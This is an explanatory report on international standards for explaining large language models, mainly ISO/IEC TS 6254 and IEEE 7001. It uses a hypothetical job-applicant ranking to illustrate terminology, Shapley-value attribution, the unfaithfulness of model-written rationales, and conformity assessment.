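# Standards and infrastructure for explaining large language models: what exists and what is missing

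## What an explanation of an AI system is, and what a standard does

An AI system is explainable to a given audience if that audience can understand the reasons for its behaviour. Regulators and standards bodies became interested in explainability as banks, hospitals, employers and public offices began to use AI systems in decisions about people. Most of their documents suit classifiers and scoring models, which take a fixed set of facts about a person and return a category or a number. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, return free text, which can include a statement of the system's own reasons. Anyone who wants to hold such a system to a standard must first decide what counts as an explanation and who could check one.

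### One ranking, four questions

Suppose an employer advertises for a warehouse manager and receives 120 applications. It has bought a recruitment product from a software company, which built it around another firm's language model. For each application, the model receives the job description, the applicant's text and some instructions, and returns a score and a one-sentence reason. The product sorts the applications by score, and the employer interviews the first ten applicants. One applicant is ranked 41st, with the reason "Limited experience of leading a team". Under the EU's AI Act, the software company is the provider, which places the system on the market, and the employer is the deployer, which uses the system in its work.

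When the applicant asks for an explanation, she may want to know about the model itself: who developed it, what sort of data it was developed from, how it performed in tests, and what its developer advises against using it for. A document written before she applied can cover this, and the same document serves all 120 applicants. Or she may want to know what the system did with her application, such as which version of the model ran and whether the software cut off her CV after the second page. She can find this out only if somebody kept a record at the time.

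Neither the document nor the record establishes why the model gave her that score. Whether the decision was defensible is a separate question. It depends on whether leading a team matters for this job, whether she really lacks the experience, and whether the employer treated similar people alike and followed discrimination law. The employer has to answer for the decision, and might do so quite well without knowing how the model works, by having a manager read her application afresh.

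People can easily offer an answer to one of these questions as if it answered another. Forty pages about a model's training and test results do not explain why the applicant ranked 41st. A complete log can show every input and output without giving a reason for any of them. A true account of why she scored low might show that the decision was indefensible, if a career break to look after a child lowered her score.

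### The vocabulary

The international vocabulary for explaining AI systems is in *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability* (2025), specification TS 6254 from a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). According to its introduction, the field suffers from "a certain terminological inconsistency". Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025) note in their research review, *Explainability of Large Language Models*, that some writers use "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably and others distinguish them. Below, interpretability research means the study of a model's internal computations to find out how it produces its outputs.

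Explainability is used here as defined in the opening sentence, which follows the ISO/IEC definition. The words "a given audience" matter because an engineer may find a system explainable that an applicant does not. Transparency means communicating appropriate information about a system, such as its limitations, data sources and design choices, to those concerned. A transparent system need not be explainable. The applicant can learn much about what the model is, and possibly what the system did, but she might still not understand her score.

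The remaining terms appear in ISO/IEC's March 2025 draft, which preceded the published text. A local explanation describes how a model arrived at a single output, and would answer "Why 41st?" A global explanation describes how the model arrives at its outputs in general, and would answer "What does this product reward?" A post hoc explanation comes from analysing a model after its training. The model's own sentence about team experience fits this last definition badly, because nobody analysed the model to get it.

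Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation identifies what influenced the output. The draft does not include the word among its thirty defined terms. The nearest term is "behavioural accuracy", which concerns how well the outcomes that an explanation leads to match the system's actual decisions. The two can differ. Suppose that career breaks cause the low scores, and that applicants with career breaks also tend to have led teams for less time. Somebody who predicted the scores from team experience alone would usually be right, so an explanation that cited team experience would have good behavioural accuracy but identify the wrong cause.

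### Rationale and justification

The most useful distinction in the draft is between two kinds of reason, rationales and justifications. A rationale is the information, or the analysis of it, on which a decision was actually based, and it identifies one or more causes as having affected the system's decision process. A justification is information sufficient to choose a given decision among the possible outcomes, without assuming which causes affected the system. ISO/IEC define an explanation as a rationale or justification expressed in a way that humans can understand.

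"Limited experience of leading a team" could be a rationale or a justification. If the model gave the applicant a lower score because she had only one year as a team leader, the sentence expresses a rationale. If her career break lowered her score instead, the sentence may still express a justification, provided that she does have little experience and that this would be enough, on the employer's criteria, to put her 41st. If she has led teams for eight years, the sentence is false. The reader cannot tell from the wording which of these is the case.

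One can test the explanation by adding four years of team leadership to her application, changing nothing else, and running the model again. A jump in the score is evidence that team experience was among the causes. An unchanged score is evidence against this, but not conclusive, since some other weakness might be enough to hold the score down.

Under the ISO/IEC definitions, a sentence with no connection to the model's computation can count as an explanation. This is a reasonable choice for a vocabulary, since a tribunal judging whether a decision was defensible often wants sound grounds for it, regardless of who thought of them or when. But the same draft says explainability is also useful for finding the causes of an incorrect decision and checking that a system decided for the right reasons, and a justification does neither. "The system provides an explanation" is therefore a weaker claim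 than it sounds, and a purchaser who reads it in a contract should ask whether it means a justification of the output or an account of how the model produced it.

### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks a token, often with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This process produces both the applicant's score and the sentence that accompanies it.

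Between the text and the probabilities lies a long calculation. Most current models use a design with the name Transformer, which turns each token into a list of numbers, a vector, and passes the vectors through many layers. The characteristic step is self-attention. As Atakishiyev and colleagues set it out, three matrices of learned numbers turn the vectors into queries $Q$, keys $K$ and values $V$, and the step yields

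$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_q}}\right)V$$

The product $QK^{T}$ compares the query of each token with the keys of the others. Dividing by the square root of $d_q$, the number of entries in a query vector, keeps the results in a workable range, and the softmax function turns them into weights that add up to one. Each token's new vector is a weighted sum of the values. After one step, the vector for "supervisor" in the applicant's CV can contain information from the dates, the career break and the employer's instructions, if these appear earlier in the text. After dozens of layers, with further operations in between, the vectors mix information from many parts of the text.

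The learned numbers are the model's parameters. Training adjusts them over a very large body of text so that the model gets better at predicting the next token. Further training then shapes how the model responds to requests, and nobody writes a rule about team leadership at either stage.

The employer might instead have used a scoring formula that gives four points for each year of leading a team, ten for a safety certificate and two for each year in the trade. An applicant with one year as a team leader, no certificate and six years in the trade would score 4 + 0 + 12 = 16. The formula is its own global explanation, and the sum is a local one. Both are faithful because the system contains nothing else. The applicant can also check on paper that a certificate would have raised her score to 26.

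All of this is lost with a language model, for several reasons. One is size. A large language model typically has billions of parameters, and according to a note in the ISO/IEC draft, even a structure with millions is not usually an intelligible representation of a decision process. The draft distinguishes two things that people often call a "black box". In a closed box, an outsider can obtain only the outputs. In an opaque box, the structure itself offers no understanding. If an employer downloads an open model and runs it on its own machines, the model is no longer closed to the employer, but it is still opaque.

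The output is also open-ended. ISO/IEC's definitions cover text, since a "decision" can be a sentence or an image, but they are worded in terms of a choice among possible outcomes, which fits a system that only accepts or rejects much better than one that writes. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10<sup>150</sup> possible strings of thirty tokens, and it is unclear what would make a piece of information "sufficient" to choose one of them. An explanation presumably has to answer a coarser question, such as why the sentence mentions team experience at all, and somebody has to decide how coarse that question should be.

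One model also serves many uses. The model that scores applicants for warehouse manager jobs may translate contracts and write software too, and its developer may never have heard of this employer. A global explanation of the model, if anyone could write it, would be mostly irrelevant to the employer, who needs an account of how the model behaves on job applications under this product's instructions.

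A further difficulty is that the model is only one component of the system. The software company writes those instructions in the prompt, the text that goes to the model ahead of each job application. The product may also retrieve past job descriptions and insert them, or call other software to extract text from a PDF. In *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Amironesei and Dunietz (2026) count only the architecture and parameters as the model. They leave whole systems to later work because they consider documentation practice for them less mature. But changing one line of the prompt can reorder the 120 applicants without altering any parameters.

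ISO/IEC treat the score as the decision and the written reason as additional output, but the model generates both as tokens in a single sequence. If the score comes first, the reason cannot have influenced it, though both may reflect the same earlier computation. If the reason comes first, it is part of the text from which the model computes the score, so it can influence the score but does not necessarily do so. Researchers have run many experiments to measure how often such reasons are faithful.

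### What a standard is and who writes one

A technical standard is a specification that a recognised body approves for repeated use and that nobody is obliged to follow. This is roughly the World Trade Organization's definition, quoted in ETSI's *Understanding standards*. Contracts and laws can give a standard more force. In Europe, harmonised standards, which the European Commission requests, have the most force. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a harmonised standard, those who follow it have a presumption of conformity with the law.

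The members of ISO and IEC are national standards bodies, such as BSI in Britain and DIN in Germany. ISO and IEC's joint subcommittee for AI, SC 42, prepared TS 6254. Countries take part through national committees, and the private sector leads the American one, INCITS/AI. According to ETSI's *The Standards Ecosystem* (2023), a 2012 EU regulation designates three European standardisation organisations: CEN, CENELEC (for electrical engineering) and ETSI (for telecommunications and information technology). IEEE, a professional association of engineers based in the United States, publishes its own standards outside both systems.

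These bodies work by consensus, which the procedural rules in the ISO/IEC *Directives* (2026) define as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. The committee's leadership judges whether consensus has been reached, and sustained opposition is not a veto.

A committee does not always produce a full standard. Under the same rules, it may publish a Technical Specification when the subject is still developing or when a draft standard has failed to win enough votes. An ISO/IEC Technical Specification may contain requirements, so readers cannot tell from the label alone whether a document has any. The European bodies use the same label for rather different things. CEN's *Technical Specifications (TS)* describes a document that national members vote on and that CEN reviews at least every three years, while at ETSI the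 committee that drafts a Technical Specification also approves it.

| Document | Purpose | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC International Standard | Settled subject | Two-thirds of the votes of participating national bodies in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| ISO/IEC Technical Specification | Subject still developing, or a draft standard that failed | Two-thirds of the votes of participating national bodies, in one eight-week ballot |
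| ISO/IEC Technical Report | Information only, no requirements or recommendations | Simple majority of the votes of participating national bodies |
| CEN Technical Specification | Can follow a European Standard that failed to win approval | Twelve-week vote of CEN's national members |
| ETSI Technical Specification | Technical requirements that users need quickly | The committee that drafted it |

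According to a circular from ISO (2026), rules in force since October 2026 require ISO and IEC to cancel a project that does not reach approval within 36 months, unless it gets an extension. Only a project for an International Standard can get one, once, for up to a year. Dozens of countries have little time to reach agreement under this deadline, even though three years is long compared with the life of a language model.

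### "Shall", "should" and "may"

The verbs in a standard show how binding its provisions are. Amironesei and Dunietz explain the ISO/IEC conventions. "Shall" marks a requirement that a product or document must meet for a claim of conformity to be valid. "Should" marks a recommendation, "may" gives permission, and "can" states a fact about what is possible. In a voluntary standard, "shall" defines what a claim of conformity means for those who choose to make one, but it doesn't oblige anyone to adopt the standard.

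For the recruitment product, one could write that the provider *shall* record which version of the model produced each score, that the employer *should* tell applicants how to ask for a review, and that the reason *may* be a single sentence. An assessor can check the first of these in an afternoon. "The system shall give a meaningful explanation" is also worded as a requirement, but two competent assessors could disagree about whether the sentence about team experience meets it.

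Checking of this kind is called conformity assessment, which means demonstrating that something fulfils specified requirements. The supplier may do it and declare the result, a customer may do it, or an independent body may test the product and issue a certificate. iTeh Standards' *FprEN ISO 17007*, a catalogue entry for a guide to writing documents suitable for conformity assessment, lists testing laboratories, inspectors, accreditation bodies and regulators among the guide's intended users. The current edition of the guide, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2026), covers documents that contain requirements for the thing being assessed, methods such as tests for assessing it, and rules for the assessment as a whole. For explanation, the methods are the weakest of the three. It is much harder to write a procedure that a laboratory could use to determine whether a stated reason is a rationale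 than to write the requirement that it be one. TS 6254 provides guidance, according to its scope.

### Infrastructure

Infrastructure here means the shared software tools, data formats, benchmarks, logs and model access that people need to produce or check an explanation. Suppose a regulator sends an auditor to find out whether team experience really lowered the applicant's score. The auditor needs a log of the exact text the model received, including the prompt and anything the product retrieved. She also needs the same version of the model, which its developer may have since withdrawn. She must be able to query the model to rerun the application with altered details, and she needs its parameters and tools that can read them to study its internal computation. To judge whether those tools give correct results, she needs a benchmark, a set of test cases with known causes for the model's output.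 If she has to examine ten recruitment products and each uses a different log format, she will spend much of her time converting logs before she can compare the products.

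## ISO/IEC TS 6254: the international specification on explainability

TS 6254 (ISO/IEC, 2025) covers who needs explanations of AI systems, when to plan for them and which methods can produce them. It is about 65 pages long and sells for 204 Swiss francs. The project took more than four years. AI Standards Hub's tracking page, *ISO/IEC CD TS 6254*, gives February 2021 as the project's first date and June 2023 as the date of a draft, and ISO/IEC published the finished text in September 2025. A Technical Specification that took this long today would exceed the new 36-month limit. While TS 6254 was in development, DIN published DIN SPEC 92001-3 (2023), which covers similar topics in a guide to explainability across an AI system's life cycle. INCITS has since adopted TS 6254 as an American specification with identical text.

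Work on the specification began nearly two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022, and the published list of abbreviations reflects this. It has no entry for large language models, but it has one for convolutional neural networks, a design used mostly for images. It also has two for versions of the contrastive explanations method, which looks for a small set of features whose presence or absence would determine a classification.

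### Guidance, with no requirements to meet

According to its scope, TS 6254 "describes approaches and methods" and "provides guidance" on when they apply. From the foreword to the opening of the clause on stakeholders, the verb "shall", which marks a requirement, appears only in a disclaimer about patents. All three annexes are "informative", which means they contain no requirements.

ISO/IEC 22989, the 2022 standard on AI concepts and terminology, gives users of TS 6254 definitions and a description of the life cycle, but does not oblige them to explain anything. Clause 2 of TS 6254 could mislead readers on this point, because it repeats a stock formula that some or all of the content of ISO/IEC 22989 "constitutes requirements of this document".

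According to the introduction, TS 6254 can also help with "compliance with regulatory requirements". Those requirements are in laws and regulations, and ISO/IEC offer a non-exhaustive list of approaches for meeting them. TS 6254 is therefore worded as guidance. The company behind the recruitment product could follow all of it or hardly any, so the employer would learn very little from a brochure saying that the product "conforms to ISO/IEC TS 6254".

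### Three definitions of explainability

The published edition of ISO/IEC TS 6254 keeps the March 2025 draft's definitions of explainability, rationale, justification and explanation word for word. Its definition of explainability differs from the one in ISO/IEC 22989, even though TS 6254 builds on that standard. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Explicability and transparency of AI processing* (2025), also known as TS 104 224, quotes the ISO/IEC 22989 definition and then adds a third.

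ISO/IEC 22989 defines explainability as the property of a system to express, in a way that humans can understand, important factors that influence its results. The two main requirements are that the factors influence the results and that the system expresses them. ITI (2022), a technology trade association, adds that such an explanation answers "why" without arguing that the decision was the best one.

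TS 6254 drops both conditions. It accepts justifications as reasons even if they influenced nothing, and the reasons can come from an engineer's analysis instead of from the system.

ETSI prefers the word "explicability", on the ground that "explainability" is not commonly accepted UK English, and treats the two as interchangeable. Its definition, however, concerns an action, which must "be able to be accounted for or understood". ETSI glosses this as "show your working". The three definitions give different results for the applicant whom the product ranked 41st:

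| What the applicant receives | ISO/IEC 22989 | TS 6254 | ETSI TS 104 224 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's sentence about team experience, which did lower her score | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| The same sentence, when her career break lowered the score and her experience is merely short | Does not count | Counts, as a justification | Doubtful, since it accounts for the score without showing the working |
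| The software company's finding, from rerunning her application, that the career break lowered the score | Doubtful, since the system did not express it | Counts | Counts |

The middle row matters most for language models because they can produce a plausible sentence about almost any decision. Under the older definition, that sentence counts as an explanation only once someone has shown that the factors it gives influenced the decision.

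ISO/IEC also changed the definition of transparency, as a note in the published edition records. In ISO/IEC 22989, appropriate information is "made available" to those concerned, while in TS 6254 it is "communicated" to them. The new wording is harder to satisfy with, for example, a web page that applicants never find.

Disagreement of this kind is common. In *Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency*, Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues compared seven documents: the AI Act, ISO/IEC 22989, the IEEE 7000 standard on ethics in system design, the 2019 ethics guidelines from the European Commission's expert group, an OECD framework for classifying AI systems, and two German guides, one from the engineering association VDE and one from the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS. They drew up 24 criteria, such as whether a document relates transparency to explaining particular outputs, and rated each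 document "yes", "no" or "unclear" on each one. At least two of them rated every document, and at least five took part in settling any disagreement over a rating.

Six of the seven documents treat explaining particular outputs as part of transparency. The exception is IEEE 7000, the only one not written mainly for AI. All seven hold that transparency depends on the audience, but they choose different audiences. Four explicitly name testers or auditors, and only the AI Act and the VDE guide clearly address regulators. ISO/IEC 22989 leaves out people who are affected by a system but do not use it. Genovesi and colleagues' examples of such people include job candidates whose applications an AI system rates. Only the AI Act deals explicitly with a company that builds its product on another company's general-purpose model, which is the arrangement behind the recruitment product. No two documents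 have fully compatible conceptions of transparency.

The authors call this a pilot study, and the ratings took a good deal of interpretation. They also rated items "unclear" when they could not fully agree, so that rating may reflect either a vague document or disagreement among the raters. Perhaps more telling is that none of their 24 criteria, which they consider exhaustive for the seven documents, concerns whether an explanation has to be true.

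Genovesi and colleagues wanted to extend the comparison to ISO/IEC 12792, a taxonomy of the information needed for transparency, which ISO/IEC (2025) have since published. They did not cover TS 6254, which would do well on audiences because its headings include users, developers, integrators, auditors, regulators and "AI subjects", the role that fits the applicant.

### Who wants an explanation, and when

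Clause 6 of TS 6254 covers each of these roles in turn. The employer is an AI user. According to ISO/IEC, such users want reassurance that a system's decisions are appropriate, and they want to be able to justify to others the actions they take based on those decisions. The examples include a judge who wants to know how reliable a bail risk score is in a given case, and a doctor considering overruling an unusual diagnosis. An employer that has to defend a shortlist is in much the same position as the judge.

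The specification gives less space to the applicant. Its clause on AI subjects begins on page 8, as do those on platform providers, system integrators, data providers, evaluators, auditors, policy makers and regulators. The general part of clause 6 also describes a loan applicant as an "end user", which blurs the distinction between a person who operates a system and a person it assesses. That distinction is important for the applicant because she never saw the product and can't ask it anything.

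Clause 7 follows the life cycle from inception to retirement. For most of the early stages, ISO/IEC separate building and testing the "explainability component" from using explanations to improve the system. In the recruitment product, the component is whatever produces the sentence next to the score. If the software company learns from explanations during testing that career breaks lower scores, it can change the prompt before any employer buys the product, whether or not applicants ever see a reason.

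This division is sensible, but the clause gives most of its space to design, development, verification and validation, the stages that matter most for a classifier. Operation and monitoring, continuous validation and re-evaluation all begin on page 14, and the next clause starts on page 15. A product built on a language model can change a great deal in operation, because the model's developer may replace the model and the software company may rewrite the prompt. An explanation component that passed its tests may therefore be explaining a different system a few months later.

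### The taxonomy and the four families of methods

ISO/IEC TS 6254 classifies explanations in clause 8 by the audience's needs, the form of the explanation and the constraints of the method. The needs include the audience's expertise and the scope, completeness and depth of the information. The forms are numeric, visual, textual, structured, example-based and interactive. The constraints include the range of models a method works on and the transparency and display it requires.

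This is useful as a worksheet. The applicant needs a short, plain-language text about one score, while an auditor needs numbers about many scores and enough detail to repeat the analysis. Filling in the worksheet would at least stop the software company from sending both the same sentence. The worksheet doesn't show whether any available method can meet those needs, and for a language model this varies a lot between the four families in clause 9.

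Empirical analysis carries over best, since much of it only requires running the system and comparing outputs. The software company could send 200 applications through the product twice, with and without a two-year career break, and compare the scores. Clause 9 also lists ablation, which means removing a component and measuring what changes. The company can delete one line of the prompt, or switch off the retrieval of past job descriptions, without access to the model's parameters. However, these tests measure the product's general tendencies, so an average loss of six points for a career break does not establish why a particular applicant came 41st.

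Inherently interpretable components are harder to find. A large language model is not one, but the company could use one alongside it. The model would read each application and fill in a form with the applicant's years of leading a team, certificates and years in the trade, and a published formula would turn the form into a score. The applicant could then check the arithmetic. Only the form-filling step would remain opaque, so she still could not find out why the model did not count her time as a "shift supervisor" as leading a team.

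Post hoc methods analyse a trained model from outside or inside. Architecture- and task-driven methods build explanation into how the system works, for example by having it generate its own rationales. These two families raise the most difficult questions for language models.

### Shapley values with three facts

ISO/IEC define a feature-based explanation as one based on input features, and give as an example a measure of how much each feature contributes to one output. The best-known measure of this kind is the Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. For a model, the features are the players and the output is the proceeds. With a set $N$ of $n$ features, the value of feature $i$ is

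$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $S$ is any set of features other than $i$, and $v(S)$ is the output when the model receives only the features in $S$. The difference in square brackets is the change in output when feature $i$ is added to $S$. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in output from adding feature $i$, over all orderings.

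Suppose that the applicant's file contains three facts that matter: one year as a team leader, a career break and a forklift licence. Somebody runs the model on every combination and obtains these scores out of 100:

| Facts the model receives | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 50 |
| Team leadership | 46 |
| Career break | 40 |
| Licence | 60 |
| Team leadership and career break | 30 |
| Team leadership and licence | 58 |
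| Career break and licence | 54 |
| All three | 40 |

Adding the year of team leadership to an empty file changes the score by −4. Adding it to the career break changes the score by −10, adding it to the licence by −2, and adding it to both by −14. The weights are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, so

$$\phi_{\text{team}}=\tfrac{1}{3}(-4)+\tfrac{1}{6}(-10)+\tfrac{1}{6}(-2)+\tfrac{1}{3}(-14)=-8$$

The same calculation gives −13 for the career break and +11 for the licence. The three values add up to −10, the difference between 50 and her actual score of 40. This property, called local accuracy, is a large part of the method's appeal because the values account for every point of the difference.

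"Limited experience of leading a team" now looks only partly true. Her short spell as team leader lowered the score, but the career break lowered it more. The −8 is also only an average over several hypothetical files. In her real file, which contained the other two facts as well, the short spell as team leader made a difference of 14 points.

### Shapley values with five hundred tokens

Three facts have eight combinations, but a language model receives tokens, and a prompt of 500 tokens has 2<sup>500</sup> subsets, or about 3 × 10<sup>150</sup>. Nobody can run the model that often, so people sample. They add the tokens one at a time in a random order, record how the score changes at each step, and average the changes over many orderings. A thousand orderings take about 500,000 runs of the model for one applicant and 60 million for all 120.

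Even a thousand orderings may be too few. If a typical token's contribution varies by about one point between orderings, its average over a thousand orderings has a standard error of about 0.03 points. A difference of ten points spread over 500 tokens averages only 0.02 points per token, which is less than that error. A few influential tokens would stand out, but the estimates for the rest would be indistinguishable from noise.

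An analyst can reduce the computation by treating whole sentences as features. Twenty-five sentences have about 33.6 million subsets, which makes sampling far more manageable. But the result then depends on how the applicant divided her text into sentences. If she mentioned her career break and her year as team leader in the same sentence, attribution by sentence cannot separate their effects.

It is also unclear what it means to withhold a token. Deleting "not" from "did not complete the safety course" turns a weakness into a strength. Replacing words with blanks produces text unlike anything an applicant would write, and the model's score may reflect the odd wording more than the missing fact. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of explanation methods for language models, lists the choice of how to remove a feature as one of the two main challenges with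 Shapley-based methods, along with the amount of computation they need.

All of this assumes that the output is a score. The formula needs $v(S)$ to be a number, and the model's written reason is a sentence. One way round this is to take the logarithm of the probability that the model would write that exact sentence $y_1,\dots,y_m$ when it receives only the tokens in $S$:

$$v(S)=\sum_{t=1}^{m}\log P(y_t\mid x_S,\,y_{<t})$$

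This gives a number that measures effects on wording, so a token that makes the model write "limited" instead of "little" receives credit even though the meaning is the same. Alternatively, the analyst can attribute each output token separately, which yields 15,000 values for a thirty-token reason and a 500-token prompt. She can also ask a yes-or-no question, such as whether the output mentions team experience. Each choice explains something different, and if a standard required "feature attribution" without specifying which to use, whoever ran the analysis would decide.

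### What recent attribution methods can do

Researchers have found ways to compute Shapley values faster. *TokenShapley* (2025) presents a method that scores each token in a context by its contribution to a given token in the response. It builds a second, simpler model that predicts by looking up the nearest matches among stored key-value pairs. An algorithm can compute exact Shapley values for this type of nearest-neighbour model in polynomial time, so the computation no longer doubles with each added token. Whether these values also hold for the language model depends on how closely the simpler model imitates it, which would have to be tested separately.

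*TracLLM* (2025) presents a method for long contexts made up of many texts, such as retrieved documents. The method computes Shapley values for groups of texts, keeps the $K$ highest-scoring groups, splits them into smaller groups, and repeats this until each group contains a single text. For example, if there are 512 texts and the method keeps three groups per round and splits each in half, it compares at most six groups per round. Six groups have 64 combinations, so the nine rounds needed to reach single texts take fewer than 600 runs.

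*TracLLM* also contains a proof that the search keeps the texts responsible for an output, provided that $K$ is at least the number of those texts. The proof covers cases where any one responsible text is enough to produce the output and cases where the model needs all of them. These are reasonable descriptions of a chatbot that copies a false claim from a retrieved web page. They fit the applicant's score badly, because her career break and team experience each changed it by degrees and increased each other's effect.

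These tools have improved, and they are most useful for finding which passage an answer came from. An auditor could use one to check whether the product retrieved the wrong job description. Explaining a judgement that draws on the whole application is harder, and much of the older evidence comes from models unlike those now in use. In the table of methods that Palikhe and colleagues compiled in 2025, the feature-attribution methods were run on BERT, GPT-2, OPT and members of the T5 family, but not on any commercial chatbot.

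### When the model generates the rationale

Two short clauses, 9.5.6 on "rationale-based processing" and 9.5.7 on "rationale generation as auxiliary output", come closest to describing a model that explains itself. In research on language, "rationale-based processing" usually means that the system picks out or writes a rationale and then bases its decision on it. In the second design, the system returns a reason alongside its decision, as the recruitment product does if it writes the score and then the sentence.

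Two products that look identical to an employer can differ in this respect. If the decision step receives the rationale but not the rest of the application, the rationale must contain everything the decision used. A language model that writes its reason before its score does not meet this condition, because it can still use the whole application when it computes the score.

In the second design, the text that the model generates after the decision might describe what the decision was based on, or it might only justify the decision. ISO/IEC assume the former by calling clause 9.5.7 "rationale generation", but that assumption would need to be tested. Atakishiyev and colleagues consider it unclear whether current models' outputs are faithful to the reasoning those models offer users.

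These clauses are guidance, so they set no test of truthfulness that a product must pass. They are also brief, since both begin on page 46 and the next subject starts on page 47. Clause 7.4.2, on evaluating the explainability component, is about two pages long, and providers can choose how to apply it. The vocabulary includes one possible measure, behavioural accuracy. An evaluator could show people the written reasons for 100 pairs of applicants and ask which applicant in each pair scored higher. If they answered correctly for 85 pairs, the reasons would have a behavioural accuracy of 85% on that test. ISO/IEC's definition sets no threshold, and a high figure would not show that the reasons named the right causes.

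### An explanation for the applicant

The general part of clause 6 is the most directly relevant to what the software company might tell her. ISO/IEC observe that several paths often lead from input to output, and that an explanation can select the aspects the end user can control. Such an explanation may prioritize what the user can understand and influence over "faithfulness" to the system's internal workings.

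There is a good argument for this. The applicant can gain more experience of leading a team, but she cannot undo a past career break, and advice she can act on may be worth more to her than a complete list of causes. In the worked example, however, she lost 13 points for the career break and 8 for team experience. A company that followed this guidance could in good faith send her the sentence about team experience and leave out the larger cause, which is also the one that might give her a legal claim. That would serve one of the aims in clause 5, strengthening confidence in the system, but undermine another, ensuring that a decision was taken for the right reasons.

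A company acting in bad faith could send the same sentence. Orange's *Explainability of artificial intelligence systems* describes an analogy from Erwan Le Merrer and Gilles Trédan, in which a nightclub bouncer turns someone away for a discriminatory reason and blames their clothes. Like the person turned away, the applicant cannot check whether the stated reason is the real one.

ISO/IEC TS 6254 covers such dangers in annex C, on concerns and limitations. In the March 2025 draft, the annex's headings include confirmation bias, over-interpretation, excessive persuasion, security and privacy, and information overload. Most of them apply to the recruitment product with little adjustment. A manager who already doubts people with thin leadership experience will find the model's sentence convincing, and Orange cites studies in which people risked trusting a system too much when its explanations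 matched their preconceptions. Information overload is the opposite hazard, since an applicant who received 500 token values would be no better informed than one who received nothing.

An explanation can also persuade people without being accurate. Palikhe and colleagues describe a comparison of a Shapley-based tool for classifying tweets with LIME, an older method that approximates a model's behaviour near one input with a simpler model. Users slightly preferred LIME overall, although it lacks local accuracy, the property that makes Shapley values add up.

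Annex C is informative, so it does not require the company to change anything. The company could choose to prepare two explanations, one for the applicant that focuses on what she can improve and one for auditors that reports the effect of the career break. The separate roles in clause 6 allow this, but TS 6254 does not require the company to write the auditors' explanation or to tell the applicant that it exists.

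## IEEE 7001: transparency in levels that can be tested

IEEE 7001-2021, *Transparency of Autonomous Systems*, sets requirements that a product can fail, which ISO/IEC TS 6254 does not. IEEE approved it in December 2021 and published it in March 2022 (IEEE, 2022), and it is free to download. Its scope, reproduced in AI Standards Hub's *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (2022), describes testable levels of transparency and requirements that "shall be met" to reach each one. The standard covers driverless cars, care robots, and software such as chatbots.

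IEEE 7001 defines "transparency" more strictly than ISO/IEC do. Information counts only if it is truthful, relevant to the causes of an action, decision or behaviour, and presented in a form that is meaningful to its audience. *Mind The Gap* (Schor, Norval and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the definition, which also includes a warning against information that is technically true but misleadingly framed. Because the definition requires truth, which the criteria of Genovesi and colleagues did not, a justification in the ISO/IEC sense would not be enough.

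### Five audiences, each with its own scale

*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft standard and the reasoning behind it. The working group, chaired by the roboticist Alan Winfield, distinguished five groups of people who need to understand a system: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, which introduces the published standard, instead describes the last group as expert advisors in litigation or administrative actions.

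Each group has a scale from 0 to 5. Level 1 describes what a well-designed product in 2021 would already have had or could easily have added. The higher levels go beyond normal practice, and some relied on unfinished research, because the working group wanted to challenge designers.

The user levels below come from the August 2021 draft. Schor and colleagues found no significant changes relevant to their study between that draft and the published standard. The investigator levels are Winfield and colleagues' abbreviated version for robots.

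| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | "barely or no transparency" | None |
| 1 | "accessible information including scenarios and general principles of operation" | A device that can record and play back the situation around the robot before and during an accident |
| 2 | "interactive training material" | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's actions |
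| 3 | A function that gives a "brief and immediate explanation of the system's most recent activity" | The same log in an open or industry-standard format, with high-level decisions added |
| 4 | A function that gives such an explanation of the system's activity "in a given situation" | The log also records the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | A "continuous explanation of the behaviour" that adapts to the user's needs and context | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

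Winfield and colleagues describe user level 3 as a "why did you just do that?" function and user level 4 as a "what would you do if … ?" function. Their July 2021 article did not yet define user level 5.

The investigator levels are cumulative, so a robot must meet levels 1 to 3 to reach level 4. The user levels are not cumulative, so a designer may offer an interactive simulation in place of a manual.

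For the general public, level 1 requires the system to identify itself as an autonomous system, and higher levels add warnings and information about the data it collects. For certifiers, the scale starts with documents that show how the manufacturer checked the system. At higher levels, they may need the source code, the materials to repeat the checks and, if the system learns, where its training data came from. The scale for lawyers is mostly about the company. It starts with certified quality management, then adds an ethical risk assessment, processes for ethical governance, and audit trails for all of these.

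For every level, an assessor asks whether the property is demonstrably present. The answer is yes or no.

### What compliance means

A system complies with IEEE 7001 if it reaches level 1 for a single group. Counting only the highest level reached in each of the five groups, there are 6<sup>5</sup> = 7,776 possible results, and all of them comply except level 0 in every group. A recruitment product could therefore qualify with only a user manual. Winfield and colleagues say it is misleading to state only that a system is compliant, and want suppliers to publish the level for each group with the evidence for it.

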